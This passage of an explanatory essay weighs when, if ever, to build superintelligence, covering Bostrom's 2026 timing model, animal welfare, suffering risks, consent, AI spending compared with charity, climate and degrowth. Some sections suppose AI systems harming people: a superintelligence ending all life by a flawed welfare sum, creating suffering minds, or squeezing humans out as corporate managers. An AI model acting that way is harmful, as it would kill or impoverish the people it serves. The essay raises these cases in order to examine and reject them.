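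Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. As a rough illustration, suppose the future lasts a billion years and every year is equally valuable. Ten million years is 1 per cent of the total, so losing them is as bad as a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

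By the same reasoning, a ten-year delay loses only a hundred-millionth of the future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million. In the 2026 model, by contrast, more than a fifth of the people counted die during a ten-year delay. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the delay must therefore bring it below about 37 per cent to be better than launching now.

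Long delays make sense only if humanity survives them. If other catastrophes have a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years, so it can't wait 10 million. Binder's model includes this danger, and in the example with that level of risk, the best wait was 38 years. Counting future people therefore favours waiting decades rather than millions of years, unless people can remove the other dangers first.

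The argument in *Astronomical Waste* also assumes that future lives would be worth living and that a good life a million years from now matters about as much as one today. Bostrom says the argument still holds if the future is discounted somewhat, but at 3 per cent a year, hardly anything beyond the next few centuries would count. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on total wellbeing, usually reject that kind of discounting.

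### Why leave future people out?

*Astronomical Waste* already contains the idea behind the 2026 paper. Bostrom concluded that what a person-affecting utilitarian should do depends on how long people now alive could live. If none of them will live to see humanity settle the stars, extinction would shorten each of their lives by about 40 years, a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease. If some of them might live that long, they have a strong reason to want technology to advance quickly, because they have to survive until it arrives. They would then need to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, which is the calculation he carried out in the 2026 paper.

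Bostrom originally planned to analyse the impersonal view in the new paper too, but he says he set it aside to keep the text from growing even longer and might never get to it. He adds that finding the best timing all things considered would require including other important factors.

One argument for leaving future people out is that almost any large decision changes who will be born. If superintelligence arrives ten years later, different couples will meet and different sperm will fertilise different eggs. The people alive in 2150 would not otherwise have existed, so the decision will not have made any of them worse off. Someone who thinks an action is bad only if it makes a particular person worse off can conclude that none of them has a complaint about the decision. But the same reasoning would excuse a government that buried nuclear waste where it would leak in 2150, as long as the policy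 also changed who was born. Most people would think the government had done something wrong.

Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of this view. He says it lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then, when people are upset, answer that he was only working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the rest of the analysis. He also criticises how the paper treats people's concern for others. As he describes it, Bostrom argues that this concern mostly cancels out because it is usually mutual. But Häggström cares about future generations, who don't appear in the model.

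Häggström is also uneasy about giving future people full weight. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 times as much as a million lives. A government that believed this could justify sacrificing 100 million people for a reduction in risk that nobody could measure. A supporter of faster AI development similarly complained online that such huge numbers make everyone alive today count for almost nothing.

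In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, a critic argued that the person-affecting view decides the answer in advance and is a bad guide for society. The critic said almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, although this would shorten nobody's life. The critic also pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on people alive now than on their descendants, and often leave those descendants with large debts. He thought "benefit existing citizens" described their behaviour better than "benefit all possible people equally". The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

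The critic is right about that difference, and another commenter suggested a way to include it. If people alive today want humanity to continue, a person-affecting view can count that wish as one of their interests. Suppose everyone values humanity's survival as much as 100 extra years of their own life, and humanity is sure to survive if nobody launches a superintelligence. Then the highest risk at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97 to 91 per cent. If they value it as much as 1,400 extra years, the limit falls to 49 per cent. So this wish changes the answer a great deal only if people value humanity's survival about as much as living for centuries themselves.

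### The case for a global ban

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares don't need to count future people to oppose building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better AI algorithms. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes them as almost certain of doom. If they are right, launching a superintelligence soon would be terrible for nearly everyone alive today. Even under Bostrom's simple model, launching would be a mistake if the risk were above 97 per cent.

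They therefore disagree with Bostrom mainly about the size of the risk. But they propose a treaty with no end date, and by his account they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. Most people alive today could be dead before the delay ends, so Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

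Others want an indefinite moratorium even if the risk is only one in ten. That is much harder to justify by the interests of existing people alone, since Bostrom's model usually recommends launching immediately at that level of risk. Its supporters need to count future people, reject the model's assumptions, or argue that nobody has the right to impose the risk.

### The break-even point for animals

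Animals can also gain or lose from a launch. Suppose that it succeeds for people. Let h be the chance that it also goes well for animals, G the size of the gain if it does, and L the size of the loss if it doesn't. The expected effect on animals is

**h × G − (1 − h) × L**

Launching is good for animals on average if h is greater than L / (G + L).

| Possible loss, compared with the possible gain | Chance of a good outcome needed to break even |
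|---|---|
| One tenth as large | 9% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times as large | 75% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% |

In the debate of March 2026, Eckerström Liedholm estimated h at about 30 per cent, while Dickens and Kankyoku each put it at about 70 per cent. Even 70 per cent is too low if the loss could be more than 2.3 times the gain. That could happen if people took wild animals to many other planets.

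The formula treats every outcome that isn't good as bad. But a superintelligence that ignored wild animals might leave a field mouse as hungry as before, and so no worse off than it would be without superintelligence. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that animals gain, a 60 per cent chance that little changes and a 10 per cent chance that they lose. The launch would then be bad for animals on average only if the loss were more than three times the gain. If the 60 per cent were counted as losses too, the launch would be bad on average once the loss exceeded 43 per cent of the gain. Eckerström Liedholm's 30 per cent is less pessimistic than it looks, because some of the outcomes that fail his strict test would still leave animals better off than today.

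Waiting also harms animals if a superintelligence would help them. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a United Nations estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012. If a superintelligence would end factory farming, a ten-year delay could mean hundreds of billions more animals on factory farms. But if people came to care more about animals in that time, the delay could also raise h. Including animals in the calculation can therefore favour either an earlier or a later launch.

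### Outcomes worse than death

Many people think that some conditions are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey in which most hospital patients with serious illnesses said that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death, and most said the same about relying on a feeding tube to live. A superintelligence might be able to keep people in much worse conditions for much longer.

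The now-or-never model can include this possibility. Let x be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and s the chance that it keeps them alive in misery for the same 1,400 years that a successful launch would give them. If each of those years is k times as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching beats never launching only if

**x + (1 + k) × s < 0.97**

If k is 1, each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two percentage points of extinction. If k is 10, it counts as much as 11, and a 9 per cent chance of such misery would rule out launching even with no chance of extinction.

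This still counts only existing people, but the victims of an s-risk might mostly be new minds. Sotala and Gloor describe several ways a superintelligence could create them. It might build worker programs that feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to guide their behaviour. It might run simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, then delete them afterwards. Even a superintelligence that wanted to maximise happiness might use suffering robots to settle space if painless ones would take longer to design, because by the figures in *Astronomical Waste*, every second it saved would allow vast numbers of happy lives.

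A superintelligence with almost the right values could be especially dangerous. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they thought the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that learned human values but gave too much weight to values like theirs could preserve a great deal of suffering. Sotala and Gloor warn that a small mistake in a plan for utopia could lead to more suffering than goals completely unlike human ones. A machine designed only to make paperclips would have little reason to keep people alive. Safety research that brought an AI close to human values, but not close enough, might therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering that is worse than extinction.

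Sotala and Gloor still support general alignment work, because most people don't want enormous suffering. They also suggest giving an AI a simple fallback goal in case its main goal fails a safety check. Another proposal is to avoid giving an AI a complete description of human values, so that a small error couldn't make it pursue the opposite of what people want.

A superintelligence could also prevent suffering that people would otherwise cause. Sotala and Gloor worry that competition might favour anxious, overworked digital minds if they did more work than happy ones. People might also create games full of conscious characters for players to hurt. A superintelligence could prevent both everywhere if it became a singleton, a single decision-maker with power over everyone else. But that power would also make any flaw in its values much more dangerous.

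Sotala and Gloor claim that risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks) are about as severe and as probable as risks of extinction. They show that such suffering could happen in many ways, but they don't estimate how likely any of them is. They also acknowledge reasons for optimism, such as that people rarely want suffering for its own sake. Many of the dangers that a superintelligence could prevent involve conscious software, which nobody is known to have built. Someone whose main concern is preventing extreme suffering therefore has little reason to hurry, even if they think a good superintelligence would eventually be the best protection.

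### Could the end of all life count as a gain?

Adding wild animals to the calculation can lead to the disturbing conclusion that the risk of extinction is a reason to launch a superintelligence. Nobody knows whether wild animals' lives are good or bad on balance, as the correction to Ng's argument showed. If the average fish has a slightly bad life, it might be given a value of −0.001, against 1 for each person. The world's 8 billion people then add up to 8 billion and its roughly 13 trillion fish to −13 billion, for a total of −5 billion. A planet with no life would score zero, so by this sum a superintelligence that destroyed all life would improve the world.

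Torres's 2025 classification of views on human extinction helps to explain what is wrong with this sum. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but they disagree about the state:

- **Equivalence views:** extinction is bad only because of the harm that people suffer while it happens. If everyone freely decided not to have children, there would be nothing bad about humanity dying out.
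- **Further-loss views:** the absence of people is an extra loss, for example because there would be no more happiness, art or science.
- **Pro-extinctionist views:** the absence of people would be better than their continued existence, for example because it would end human suffering or the damage people do to nature.

Bostrom's 2026 model fits an equivalence view, since it counts only the years that existing people lose. *Astronomical Waste* takes a further-loss view. The sum with the fish leads to a pro-extinctionist conclusion, but it goes further than most pro-extinctionists do. It compares only totals, so the result is the same whether people stop having children or something kills them. Torres reports that most pro-extinctionists reject any method that would cause suffering or cut lives short. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, thinks it would be better if there were no people,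 but he accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children.

Most writers therefore take the result as a sign that the sum is wrong. People have a claim not to be killed, and sparing fish from bad lives doesn't cancel it. The sum also treats removing an animal as equal to removing its suffering. A superintelligence powerful enough to destroy all life could probably prevent much hunger and disease instead, which would help the animals without killing anyone.

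The inputs are also far too uncertain for such a decision. If the value of a fish's life is −0.0005 instead of −0.001, the total becomes positive. Ng's argument that suffering dominates in nature went uncorrected for 24 years, until he and Groff found the mistake. If someone had acted on the argument in that time by ending all life, nobody could have corrected it.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that if an AI concludes that it should kill millions of innocent people, its designers should suspect that it is misaligned, because misalignment was always much more likely than their wanting it to kill those people. Barrington recommends training AI systems to refuse certain acts, however much good they expect to result. A person who calculates that all life should be ended has just as much reason to suspect the calculation.

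### May a few companies take the risk for everyone?

If some acts are wrong however large their expected benefits, the builders of a superintelligence may also face moral limits on what they can do. Barrington imagines beings that turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can. An AI that maximised wellbeing might replace humanity with them. He argues that a few engineers have no right to create technology directed at destroying other people's lives and communities. He adds that society doesn't let elected officials do whatever they think will produce the most value, and that similar limits should plausibly apply to people whose technology will affect all of humanity.

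A laboratory that hopes to cure cancer with superintelligence risks killing people without intending to, and absolute rules have trouble with risk. A rule against any chance of killing someone would forbid driving to the supermarket, while a rule against only actions certain to kill would allow a 99 per cent chance of death. Barrington would consider the probability and severity of the harm together, and ignore the risk only if the combination is small enough. This would permit the drive to the supermarket. But a launch with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which rises to 800 million if the chance is 10 per cent. Barrington proposes the rule for AI systems, but it would be odd to hold their makers to a lower standard.

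*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares the choice to build superintelligence to a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a bridge starts to lift in front of you, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car.

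Supporters of building superintelligence can answer that it would offer much more than five minutes saved. Suppose one passenger is bleeding to death and the hospital is across the bridge. The jump might then be worth the risk, but the driver should still ask everyone first, and the other passengers might reasonably say no.

In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban. He asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

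In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be developed "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. Both conditions must hold, so the ban would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public didn't want it. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and right among the signatories. The statement's website later showed more than 71,000 signatures.

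The signatories aren't asking for an end to all AI. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, says that AI tools could help solve pressing problems, but criticizes companies for pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without broad public consent. The statement doesn't specify how many scientists would have to agree or which countries' citizens would count as the public, so companies and governments could argue for years about whether anyone had met its conditions.

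Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with its position and only 5 per cent support for the status quo. This suggests that the companies lack public consent, but the institute is a campaigning organisation, and poll results can depend heavily on wording. Someone might agree that companies should wait until superintelligence is safe, but hesitate if asked whether they should wait while millions of people die of diseases it might cure. People who supported a launch after hearing only about the cures wouldn't have given informed consent either.

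### People who die during the wait

Supporters of an early launch can also use the argument about consent against delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and nobody asked them whether they wanted to wait for safer AI. A prohibition would also be a decision some people made for everyone else.

In another online discussion, one commenter argued that failing to provide a cure is different from causing a disease. A patient can sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. A supporter of faster development replied that a government forcing AI companies to slow down is like someone stopping a life-saving operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head.

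A ban is more like stopping the surgeon than retiring early, because it prevents people from doing work they want to do. But an ordinary operation endangers only the patient. If it had a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in the hospital, the other patients could fairly insist that the surgeon stop, even if the person being operated on would die. They would have much less right to stop the operation if the chance were one in a billion, since people accept tiny risks from one another whenever they share a road. The consent argument's strength therefore depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is.

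Voting wouldn't remove the conflict between people who need a cure soon and people who can wait. A young and healthy majority could choose a delay that most old people wouldn't survive. A majority could also approve a launch that ended up killing people who voted against it. Animals and future people couldn't vote. Scientific agreement about safety would give future people some protection, because they will exist only if humanity survives. It might not protect animals, since scientists could agree that a superintelligence was safe and controllable even if the people controlling it planned to keep every factory farm open.

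## What does superintelligence cost, and what else could the money do?

Even if everyone on Earth agreed to the risk, building superintelligence would use money, electricity and skilled people that could do good elsewhere. Technology companies spend vast sums on AI, though much of that money has little to do with superintelligence, and hardly any of it would otherwise have gone to charity. Critics often ask how many lives the same money could save, and the comparison is worth making with those limits in mind.

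### What the companies spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. Between July and September the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

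These totals are a poor measure of what superintelligence costs. They include ordinary cloud computing, such as storing photos and running company websites, and Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. They leave out researchers' salaries and other companies' spending. The four companies don't publish how much of the money goes to frontier AI, the most capable models.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much data centre spending goes to AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3 per cent of the world's electricity. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) projects that AI-focused data centres will triple their use by then, while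 conventional ones will grow by 40 per cent. For those growth rates to fit the totals, AI-focused centres must have used about a third of data centre electricity in 2025 and would use slightly more than half in 2030. The agency's newer forecast for 2030 is a little higher, at 1,000 terawatt-hours. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase in electricity use, so it probably accounts for most of the new spending too.

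Most of the electricity for AI now goes into running finished models (inference) rather than training new ones. *The IEA Weighs in* quotes the agency's finding that the balance has "shifted decisively from training to inference". If every laboratory gave up on superintelligence but kept selling chatbots and coding tools, many of today's data centres would still have plenty of customers. But the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because companies use the income from today's models, and often the same chips, to develop the next ones. The attempt to build superintelligence therefore costs less than the headline figure, but nobody outside the companies can say how much less.

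### Emissions, water and skilled people

According to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, or 0.5 per cent of all emissions from burning fuel. The agency now expects about 350 million tonnes in 2035. Emissions depend heavily on where companies build. According to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, natural gas will supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for AI data centres in the United States by 2030, and coal will supply about half in China. In the European Union, renewables will supply nearly 70 per cent of the electricity for data centres.

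AI data centres also need a great deal of cooling. The IEA estimates that a single rack of servers gives off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Many cooling systems work by evaporating water, and the power stations that supply the data centres often need water too. Using a million litres does far more harm in a dry region than beside a large lake, so a world total would be a poor measure of the harm.

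Skilled people may be harder to replace than money. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using AI. They compete with AI companies for some of the same engineers, so building more powerful AI can slow the use of existing AI to save energy.

### How many lives could 1 per cent save?

One per cent of $730 billion, the middle of the range for 2026, is $7.3 billion. At roughly $5,000 per life, that would save about 1.46 million people. The more specific cost estimates below come from *Our Top Charities* by GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. They describe grants GiveWell directed between 2022 and 2024.

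| Programme | Estimated cost per life saved | Lives saved by $7.3 billion at that price |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 2.1 million |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 | 1.8 million |
| Cash incentives for childhood vaccines | $4,500 | 1.6 million |
| Nets to prevent malaria | $5,500 | 1.3 million |

A net costs about $6, so $5,500 would pay for more than 900. Most children who receive a net would have survived anyway, and some families don't use theirs, so charities have to hand out hundreds to prevent one death.

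GiveWell (2017) warns donors not to take these estimates literally, because they depend on limited data, educated guesses and judgements about how to compare a life saved with a higher income. Studies also tend to cover well-run programmes in suitable places, so GiveWell has to guess how much worse the results will be elsewhere. In 2011 it checked an estimate from a widely used report on health programmes and found that errors had made the published figure wrong by a factor of about 100.

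### Could charities use the money?

Charities could not spend $7.3 billion at those prices in one year, because nets would have to save 1.3 million people from malaria, which kills about 600,000 a year.

GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) says that $303 million, or 71 per cent of the money it directed in 2025, went to programmes other than its top charities. That implies a total of about $427 million, so $7.3 billion is 17 times as much. Even much smaller sums can be hard to spend quickly. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving, one of GiveWell's largest supporters, announces a $175 million gift and predicts that practical limits will probably stop GiveWell from spending it all that year.

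Extra money would also go to less effective programmes, because donors fund the best ones first. GiveWell estimates its 2025 grants did 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, on average, but it would consider anything that did at least 8 times as much. A grant that only just qualified would do half as much good per dollar as the average one. Coefficient Giving's experience also suggests a higher cost per life saved. It believes its first $1 billion or so for GiveWell's recommendations saved over 100,000 lives, or about $10,000 each, although some of that money was for other benefits, such as preventing anaemia.

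The figure of 1.46 million lives is too high, at least for one year, but $7.3 billion would still save 730,000 people at $10,000 per life, or 146,000 at $50,000. Charities could also spread the money over ten years, which would give them an extra $730 million a year and time to train staff and find new programmes.

### What the money costs a company or a government

Investors seeking a profit would almost certainly not have given the $7.3 billion away. Some of it came from companies that seem to have replaced payments to shareholders with spending on data centres. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*, a Turkish news report, reports that Alphabet and Meta spent nothing on share buybacks in the first nine months of 2026, after spending more than $66 billion in the same period of 2025. A ban on frontier AI would probably send much of the data-centre money back to shareholders.

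AI spending has an opportunity cost even if the shareholders would never have given the money away. Someone who spends $5,500 on a watch could have saved a child's life, whether or not they ever considered it. But the shareholders' likely behaviour matters to anyone who wants to stop AI spending to help the poor, because stopping it wouldn't move the money to the poor.

Unlike a donation, an investment can also earn the money back. If $7.3 billion earned 10 per cent a year for ten years, it would grow to about $19 billion, and the investor could donate all of that. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's largest funder, for example, plans to give more because its assets grew by about half between the end of 2023 and late 2025. But few investors promise to donate their profits, and the money would come too late for children who die in the meantime.

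A company mostly compares building a data centre with other ways of making money. It doesn't have to count the harm from its emissions, or from a superintelligence that kills people, unless laws or customers make it. Governments can make companies pay some of the costs they would otherwise leave to others. For example, the IEA suggests that special electricity tariffs could divide the cost of new power lines fairly, so households don't pay for a data centre's connection.

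A government can also tax AI spending and use the money for something else. A 1 per cent levy on the four companies' AI spending would raise up to $7.3 billion, though it would raise less if they cut their spending or moved it abroad. The government could then choose to spend the money on malaria nets, but it could also pay for nets without taxing AI. After cuts in foreign aid closed or weakened clinics in Somalia, GiveWell estimated that a $3 million grant for health care there would prevent more than 550 deaths. Governments that cut aid could have paid for that care whatever they thought about superintelligence.

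### Where an altruist should put the next dollar

Suppose someone donates $5,000 to help build superintelligence sooner. The four companies spend about $23,000 a second, so if progress were proportional to their spending, the donation would bring superintelligence forward by about a fifth of a second. Nearly two people die every second, so even if superintelligence ended all deaths the moment it arrived, the donation would save about 0.4 lives, while a top charity could save about one with the same money.

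If superintelligence gave centuries of life to everyone who survived until the launch, a child saved by the charity would gain them too if still alive by then, so supporters can't count those years only for the people saved by an earlier launch. A better argument for their side is that a donor could fund the part of the work that matters most. If only a tenth of the spending brings superintelligence closer, $5,000 spent on that tenth would do ten times as much and save about four people. But bottlenecks could make the gain in time much smaller, and the launch might kill everyone. The calculation can favour either choice, depending on guesses that nobody can check.

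Laboratories that can raise billions of dollars from investors have little need for donations. Unprofitable work, such as independent safety research or making AI consider animals, depends much more on donors. An altruist who agrees with Gloor that AI deserves priority would therefore usually do more good by funding work on steering AI than by funding another data centre.

Comparing AI safety work with malaria nets is difficult because nobody can count the catastrophes it prevents. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each estimated the value of a sample of the other's grants. Their estimates differed by only about 11 per cent for GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested programmes. But for Coefficient Giving's grants, many of which fund policy or research, its own estimates were about three times as high as GiveWell's. Estimates for AI safety would probably diverge even more,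 since researchers have never observed a superintelligence.

Coefficient Giving deals with this by funding both kinds of work. It expects GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over a tenth of its giving in 2026. One of the two people who explained the decision thinks spreading money across different views of how to do good is valuable in itself, while the other thinks the estimates of value already include most of that benefit.

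People who give their time have to consider what they are good at and who would do the job otherwise. An engineer who joins a laboratory mostly replaces the next-best applicant, so the difference they make may be small. The engineer might do more good at a grid operator that can't find anyone else with the same skills. A nurse who is good at running vaccination campaigns probably shouldn't retrain as an AI researcher just because AI matters more in the abstract.

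### Betting on AI to fix the climate

Some people have argued against restraining AI because it could help solve climate change. In October 2024, an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, whether AI's demand for energy was compatible with climate goals. ITPro reported that he said people would miss those goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI and still have the problem. He also thought companies would make AI more efficient to save on electricity.

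In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies and asks whether the technology is valuable enough to justify the bet. The stake is a reason to check Schmidt's argument carefully, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

The IEA's figures partly support him. The agency estimates that wide use of existing AI tools could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit that year. AI can find methane leaks in satellite images, choose shorter routes for lorries, and cut the energy large buildings use for heating and cooling by about 10 per cent.

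But the agency says there is "no momentum" to ensure that people adopt these tools widely, and that the total effect could be marginal. Companies lack data and skilled staff, and some rules prevent them from sharing the data they have. Some tools could also raise emissions. Self-driving cars, for example, waste less fuel but could attract people who used to take the train. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that AI's infrastructure is growing faster than the reforms needed to support it.

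Even if everything went well, AI would save the equivalent of only about 5 per cent of energy-related emissions, according to an IEA estimate reported in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025). These savings would come from narrow AI, so they are a reason to improve building controls but only a weak reason to build superintelligence. However, the estimate leaves out possible breakthroughs, which Schmidt's bet depends on.

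Schmidt's own explanation of why people will miss their goals also weakens his argument. If people fail because they aren't organised, a better invention might not help, since governments already know many ways to cut emissions. His best answer is that a good enough invention makes organisation less important. If a superintelligence designed a clean power station that was much cheaper than burning coal, companies would build it without a treaty. They would still need years to replace the world's power stations, and some governments would protect their coal mines.

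His choice between betting on AI and constraining it also leaves out a third option. Governments could let companies build data centres on condition that they pay for new clean power. That would slow some projects, but AI could still solve the problem if it is capable of doing so.

### Does a promised solution weaken action now?

Expecting a solution later can be a sensible reason to do less now. Suppose a country could spend $100 million to prevent $150 million of damage. If there is an even chance that AI will later prevent the same damage at no cost, the expected benefit of acting now falls to $75 million, and the country should wait. But if the true chance is only 10 per cent, the expected benefit is $135 million, and the country should act now. Exaggerated promises about AI can therefore do harm even if everyone responds to them rationally.

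This reasoning works only for damage that a later solution could still prevent. Burning fuel releases about 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. If people waited ten years for a superintelligence, it would have to deal with up to 350 billion more tonnes, some of which they could have avoided. The reasoning fails completely for a child who will die of malaria this year, because a future cure can't bring the child back. If anything, the prospect of a cure makes a bed net more valuable now, because a child who survives might live to benefit from the cure.

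There is little direct evidence that promises about AI have weakened climate action. Elsayed-Ali (2025) notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that AI's triumphs will include "fixing the climate", and that Google and Microsoft often advertise their use of AI for sustainability while their emissions have risen by 48 and 29 per cent respectively. But those emissions might have risen just as much without the promises, since customers want AI whether or not it helps the climate. Schmidt's remark is stronger evidence because he used the future solution to argue against limits, but it is one man's opinion and doesn't show that any government changed its policy.

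Climate researchers have the same worry about solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Experiments have tested whether hearing about it makes people less willing to cut emissions, with mixed results. Some people relax when they hear of a technical fix, while others decide that the problem must be serious if scientists are considering something so drastic. The promise of superintelligence could affect people either way.

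### Is a growing economy a bad place to create superintelligence?

Some economists think the pursuit of growth is itself the danger. Supporters of degrowth want economies to use less energy and fewer materials, and to share more of what they produce. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagines that researchers have solved the technical problem of giving an AI the right goals, but companies create superintelligence in an economy where governments hardly interfere with markets.

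Pueyo's argument starts from the money that a company keeps and can use to grow. In simplified form:

**money kept = output − wages − payments to owners − wear and tear − taxes**

A company that keeps more money can grow faster. If two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 5 per cent, the first will be about ten times as large after 50 years. Competition therefore favours companies that pay as little as possible to workers, owners and governments, even if nobody intended this. Superintelligent managers would be extremely good at cutting those payments. Eventually the companies might sell mostly to one another, leaving people with little income and no useful role. Pueyo thinks even the rich would lose out, because companies that paid no dividends would outgrow those that did.

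Bostrom has suggested that in an immensely rich economy, even a tiny share of the wealth would make everyone well off. Pueyo replies that this depends on what people can buy. If the economy grew mainly through digital services while farmland stayed scarce, companies could outbid people for land and energy, and food might become too expensive for someone with a tiny share. Greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily protect nature, because companies could use the savings to expand.

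Pueyo's argument shows that an AI could serve its company perfectly and still be terrible for people. But the thought experiment assumes that almost nothing restrains companies, and in practice their owners still can. Alphabet and Meta kept more money when they stopped buying back shares, which is consistent with Pueyo's argument. Investors then sold shares in response to the latest spending figures, and the four companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Owners' power to restrain companies could fade if AI systems also made the investment decisions, which is a reason to set rules before they do.

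Pueyo doubts that such rules would work, partly because software is harder to regulate than nuclear material. The difference is smaller now that frontier AI depends on enormous data centres, which inspectors could visit. The IEA has tracked 93 data centres built specifically for AI. Governments could also tax companies and give citizens a share of the profits without ending growth, although companies would lobby against this and might move to countries with lower taxes.

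Growth also matters to the people the indirect route is supposed to help. A family living on $2,000 a year needs more food, medicine and electricity. Without growth, providing these would require redistribution from rich countries on a far larger scale than today's aid. Many supporters of degrowth accept this and want only rich countries' economies to shrink. But most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China. If only one of these countries gave up growth, companies in the other could keep racing to build superintelligence.

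## Can people solve these problems without superintelligence?

Without superintelligence, people have already done some of what supporters of building it hope it will do. They eradicated smallpox, greatly reduced child deaths and extreme poverty, and drove a flesh-eating parasite out of North America. But the parasite has returned, and progress against child deaths and poverty has slowed sharply since about 2015.

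### How people reduced disease and poverty

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner had shown in 1796 that vaccination could prevent it, yet the disease still infected more than 10 million people a year in 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign. Its teams searched for each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it, which took far less vaccine than trying to reach everyone. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. People had a vaccine for about 170 years before they organised the final campaign, which took only about ten years.

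Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate because it infected only people and its rash made patients easy to find. Governments began a similar campaign against polio in 1988 and still haven't finished, partly because most infected people have no symptoms.

Child deaths fell through many smaller advances, such as vaccines, cleaner water and better care at birth. The chance of dying before the age of five fell from nearly one in four in 1950 to one in 11 in 1990 and one in 27 in 2024 (Parrou and Kraus, 2026, *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*). Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, has by its own count helped to immunise 1.3 billion children and save 23 million lives (*Annual progress report 2025*).

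The number of people in extreme poverty, now defined as living on less than $3 a day, fell from about 2.3 billion in 1990 to 811 million in 2026, according to the World Bank's overview, *Poverty*. Their share of the world's population fell from more than two in five to one in ten. Much of this decline came from economic growth in Asia, above all in China, on a scale that no charity could have paid for.

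### Why progress has slowed

UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that the death rate of young children fell by 3.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 per cent a year since. At the slower pace, the rate takes about 46 years to halve, rather than 18. In 2024, 4.9 million young children died, about a million more than would have died if the earlier pace had continued.

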